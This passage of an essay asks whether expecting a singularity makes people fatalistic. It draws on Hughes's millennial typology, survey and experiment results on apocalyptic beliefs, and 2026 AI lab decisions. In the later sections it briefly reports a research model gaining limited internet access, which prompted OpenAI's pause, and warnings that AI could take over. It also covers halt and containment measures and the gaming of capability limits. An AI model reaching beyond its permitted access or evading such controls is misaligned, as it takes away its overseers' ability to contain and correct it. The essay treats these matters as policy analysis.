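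They don't test their claim about races, but the atomic bomb is a suggestive case, because fear of a rival started a race that had only one serious competitor. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near one. The work continued anyway, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving.

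Fisher and Severini think that recognizing how hard it is to be confident about such predictions would give governments and companies room to make choices. This is right about predictions that the singularity will come whatever people decide. But doubt about whether superintelligence is possible could discourage action, because people who think it is impossible have no reason to prepare for it. A person can also be certain that it is technically possible and still think a treaty could prevent it.

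### Fatalists and activists

James Hughes tried to work out which expectations make people passive. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he borrowed a classification from Christian theology.

Premillennialists expect the world to get much worse until Christ returns and puts it right. Most are fatalists, who think people can't change the timing or the outcome and can only save as many souls as possible beforehand. Postmillennialists think people have to establish the kingdom of heaven on Earth themselves, and this belief inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol. Amillennialists think the promised age has already begun, through an institution such as the Church.

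By this classification, most people who expect a singularity resemble the fatalists. Hughes found that they usually describe technology as progressing regardless of human choices, and doubt that wars, bans or energy crises would stop it. Kurzweil, for example, insists that the trends he describes continued through wars, plagues and depressions.

Yet Kurzweil has not behaved like a fatalist. In 2005 he issued a joint statement with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had called for people to give up certain dangerous technologies voluntarily. They condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as a recipe for a weapon. They wanted scientific organizations to agree internationally to limit such publications, and they called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. (Within a year or so, a team at the US National Institutes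 of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine, so publishing it also did some good.)

Some of Hughes's other examples also suggest that doctrine predicts behaviour poorly. He counts the preacher Pat Robertson among the premillennialists, but Robertson ran for president. Classical Marxists held that capitalism would destroy itself, and many spent their lives trying to hasten its end. People may work harder for a cause they are sure will win.

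Hughes lists four errors: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and the messianic belief that a particular person or project has a unique role in saving the world. He thinks all four lead people to undervalue collective political action. In the AI industry, the messianic error seems the most dangerous. Someone who believes that only his laboratory can build superintelligence safely will still act, but has little reason to ask the public for permission. Hughes warns that people who find politics too slow may also come to accept authoritarian leaders or violence.

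Fear of catastrophe can also be useful. In the late 1990s, programmers realized that many old computer systems stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many analysts credit the repairs, though people still dispute whether all of them were necessary. But the programmers knew when the problem would occur and what to fix, while people who worry about superintelligence don't know either.

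### What surveys and experiments show

Psychologists have measured how people who expect the end of the world respond to large risks. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 American adults. Respondents answered how soon they thought the end would come, whether humans would cause it, whether divine or supernatural forces would, how much influence they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

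The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five types of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. Participants rated how serious the risk was, how far they would tolerate it and whether they would support extreme action against it. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* lists the extreme actions: spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

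Of the participants, 28.9% thought the world would end in their lifetime. People who felt the end was near saw the risks as more serious, as did people who thought humans would cause it. Those who felt the end was near also supported extreme action more, rather than giving up. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* links this support to holding both beliefs, but a fuller account by Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, links it only to the belief that the end is near. In both accounts, people who expected divine forces to cause the end supported extreme action less.

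According to Petrova, these patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. But the survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Asking about overthrowing the government is also a strange way to measure willingness to act, since that may not be a sensible response to a pandemic.

The survey did not ask about the singularity. If its results carry over, the effect of expecting one should depend on what people think will cause it. Someone who thinks particular companies are about to cause it might support strong measures against those companies. Someone who thinks technology advances on its own may respond more like a person who expects God to end the world.

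Participants who thought the end would be good were more tolerant of risk. Matthew Billet, who led the study, told the broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. Some people who build AI fit this description. If Billet is right, the concern should be that they will take too many risks on everyone else's behalf.

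People's survey answers may have little to do with how they live. In a May 2012 Ipsos poll, 8% of respondents around the world named December 2012 as the date of the apocalypse. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) remarks that few of them seem to have taken out large loans in the expectation of never having to repay them. Although this is an unmeasured impression, it is a good reason to look at behaviour.

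Saving is one behaviour that researchers can measure. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod compared American saving with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. He found that Americans saved less when the clock was closer to midnight. Researchers could similarly ask people when they expect the singularity, then compare their pension contributions or see whether they start careers that take ten years of training. Low savings wouldn't prove that someone had given up, though, because people who expect machines to make everyone rich also have a reason to spend now.

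Another concern is that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

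The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One result from the second study supported the distraction theory, as the same headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of significance after correction, and the larger third study did not find it.

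This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction for a few minutes doesn't make people care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure belief in the singularity either, and these results are ratings, not actions. Someone who has expected superintelligence for ten years may differ from someone who has just read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects what institutions fund and regulate. A common argument is that this talk attracts investment to AI and so draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people more afraid.

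Most people may ignore warnings about superintelligence for reasons other than fatalism. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages dealt with subjects closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If people fail to act because the danger seems remote, someone who expected a singularity soon might be easier to mobilize.

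### What believers have done

Organized believers in the singularity have been active. The word "Singularitarian" dates from 1991, when it meant someone who believed in the concept of a singularity. It later came to mean an activist who tries to bring one about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which made working towards the singularity part of the definition, and co-founded an institute to bring it about sooner. Within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making one that was. That work became one of the origins of AI safety research.

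The same expectation led Yudkowsky first to hurry and then to urge caution. But activists are a biased sample of believers, because someone who in 2000 expected a singularity and decided to wait for it would have left no organization or manifesto to study.

The same division appears in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Richard Socher also takes self-improving AI seriously, but his $4.65 billion startup, Recursive, is building it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, quotes him dismissing "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" that people disguise as research.

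Some companies have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause shows that people can stop this technology, at least briefly. But because it followed a specific incident, it is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for a danger it had only predicted.

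Anthropic delayed work as a precaution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

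The waiting period sets a minimum time between generations, which would rule out singular growth but not very fast growth. If each generation took only the required 14 days and doubled capability, capability would double 26 times in a year, rising about 67-million-fold. The rule also covers only one company.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a broader limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, this time on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that labs would agree on the limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

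OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the limit by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so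 a company could stay within the limit while its models became far more capable. This is a serious flaw in the measure, but it doesn't weaken the case for a limit. Two rival companies were at least arguing about how to restrain themselves, which Vinge's claim gave little reason to expect.

Altman went further in a podcast two days later. He called the singularity imminent, but doubted that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong. He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, though he had called the future unstoppable five years earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he called the need for limits a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist. He doesn't think the limit has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

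### Who gets to act

These examples refute the claim that expecting a singularity always makes people passive, but they don't refute Fisher and Severini, who would expect believers to be busy building. Anthropic and OpenAI went on developing more capable models throughout the autumn. Altman asked for common limits, which fits the view that a company stopping alone would only give a rival the lead. Anthropic's delay is an exception because nobody else had to agree to it, but it set the company back only weeks.

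The examples also come from people with unusual influence. Altman and Amodei can delay a training run by giving an order, and well-known researchers like Christiano can get their warnings heard. We learn very little from these examples about a nurse who hears that the singularity is near and decides there is nothing she can do. If she can't affect a training run, that is because a few companies make the decision, and a different law could change that.

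Accounts differ on who Altman thinks should set the limits. Stanciuc reports that he wants AI labs to agree on them, while Sanders reports that he wants governments to impose them. The nurse can only hope that the labs choose well, but she has a vote if governments decide. In that case, ordinary politics, which the singularity was supposed to make irrelevant, could help determine how fast it comes.
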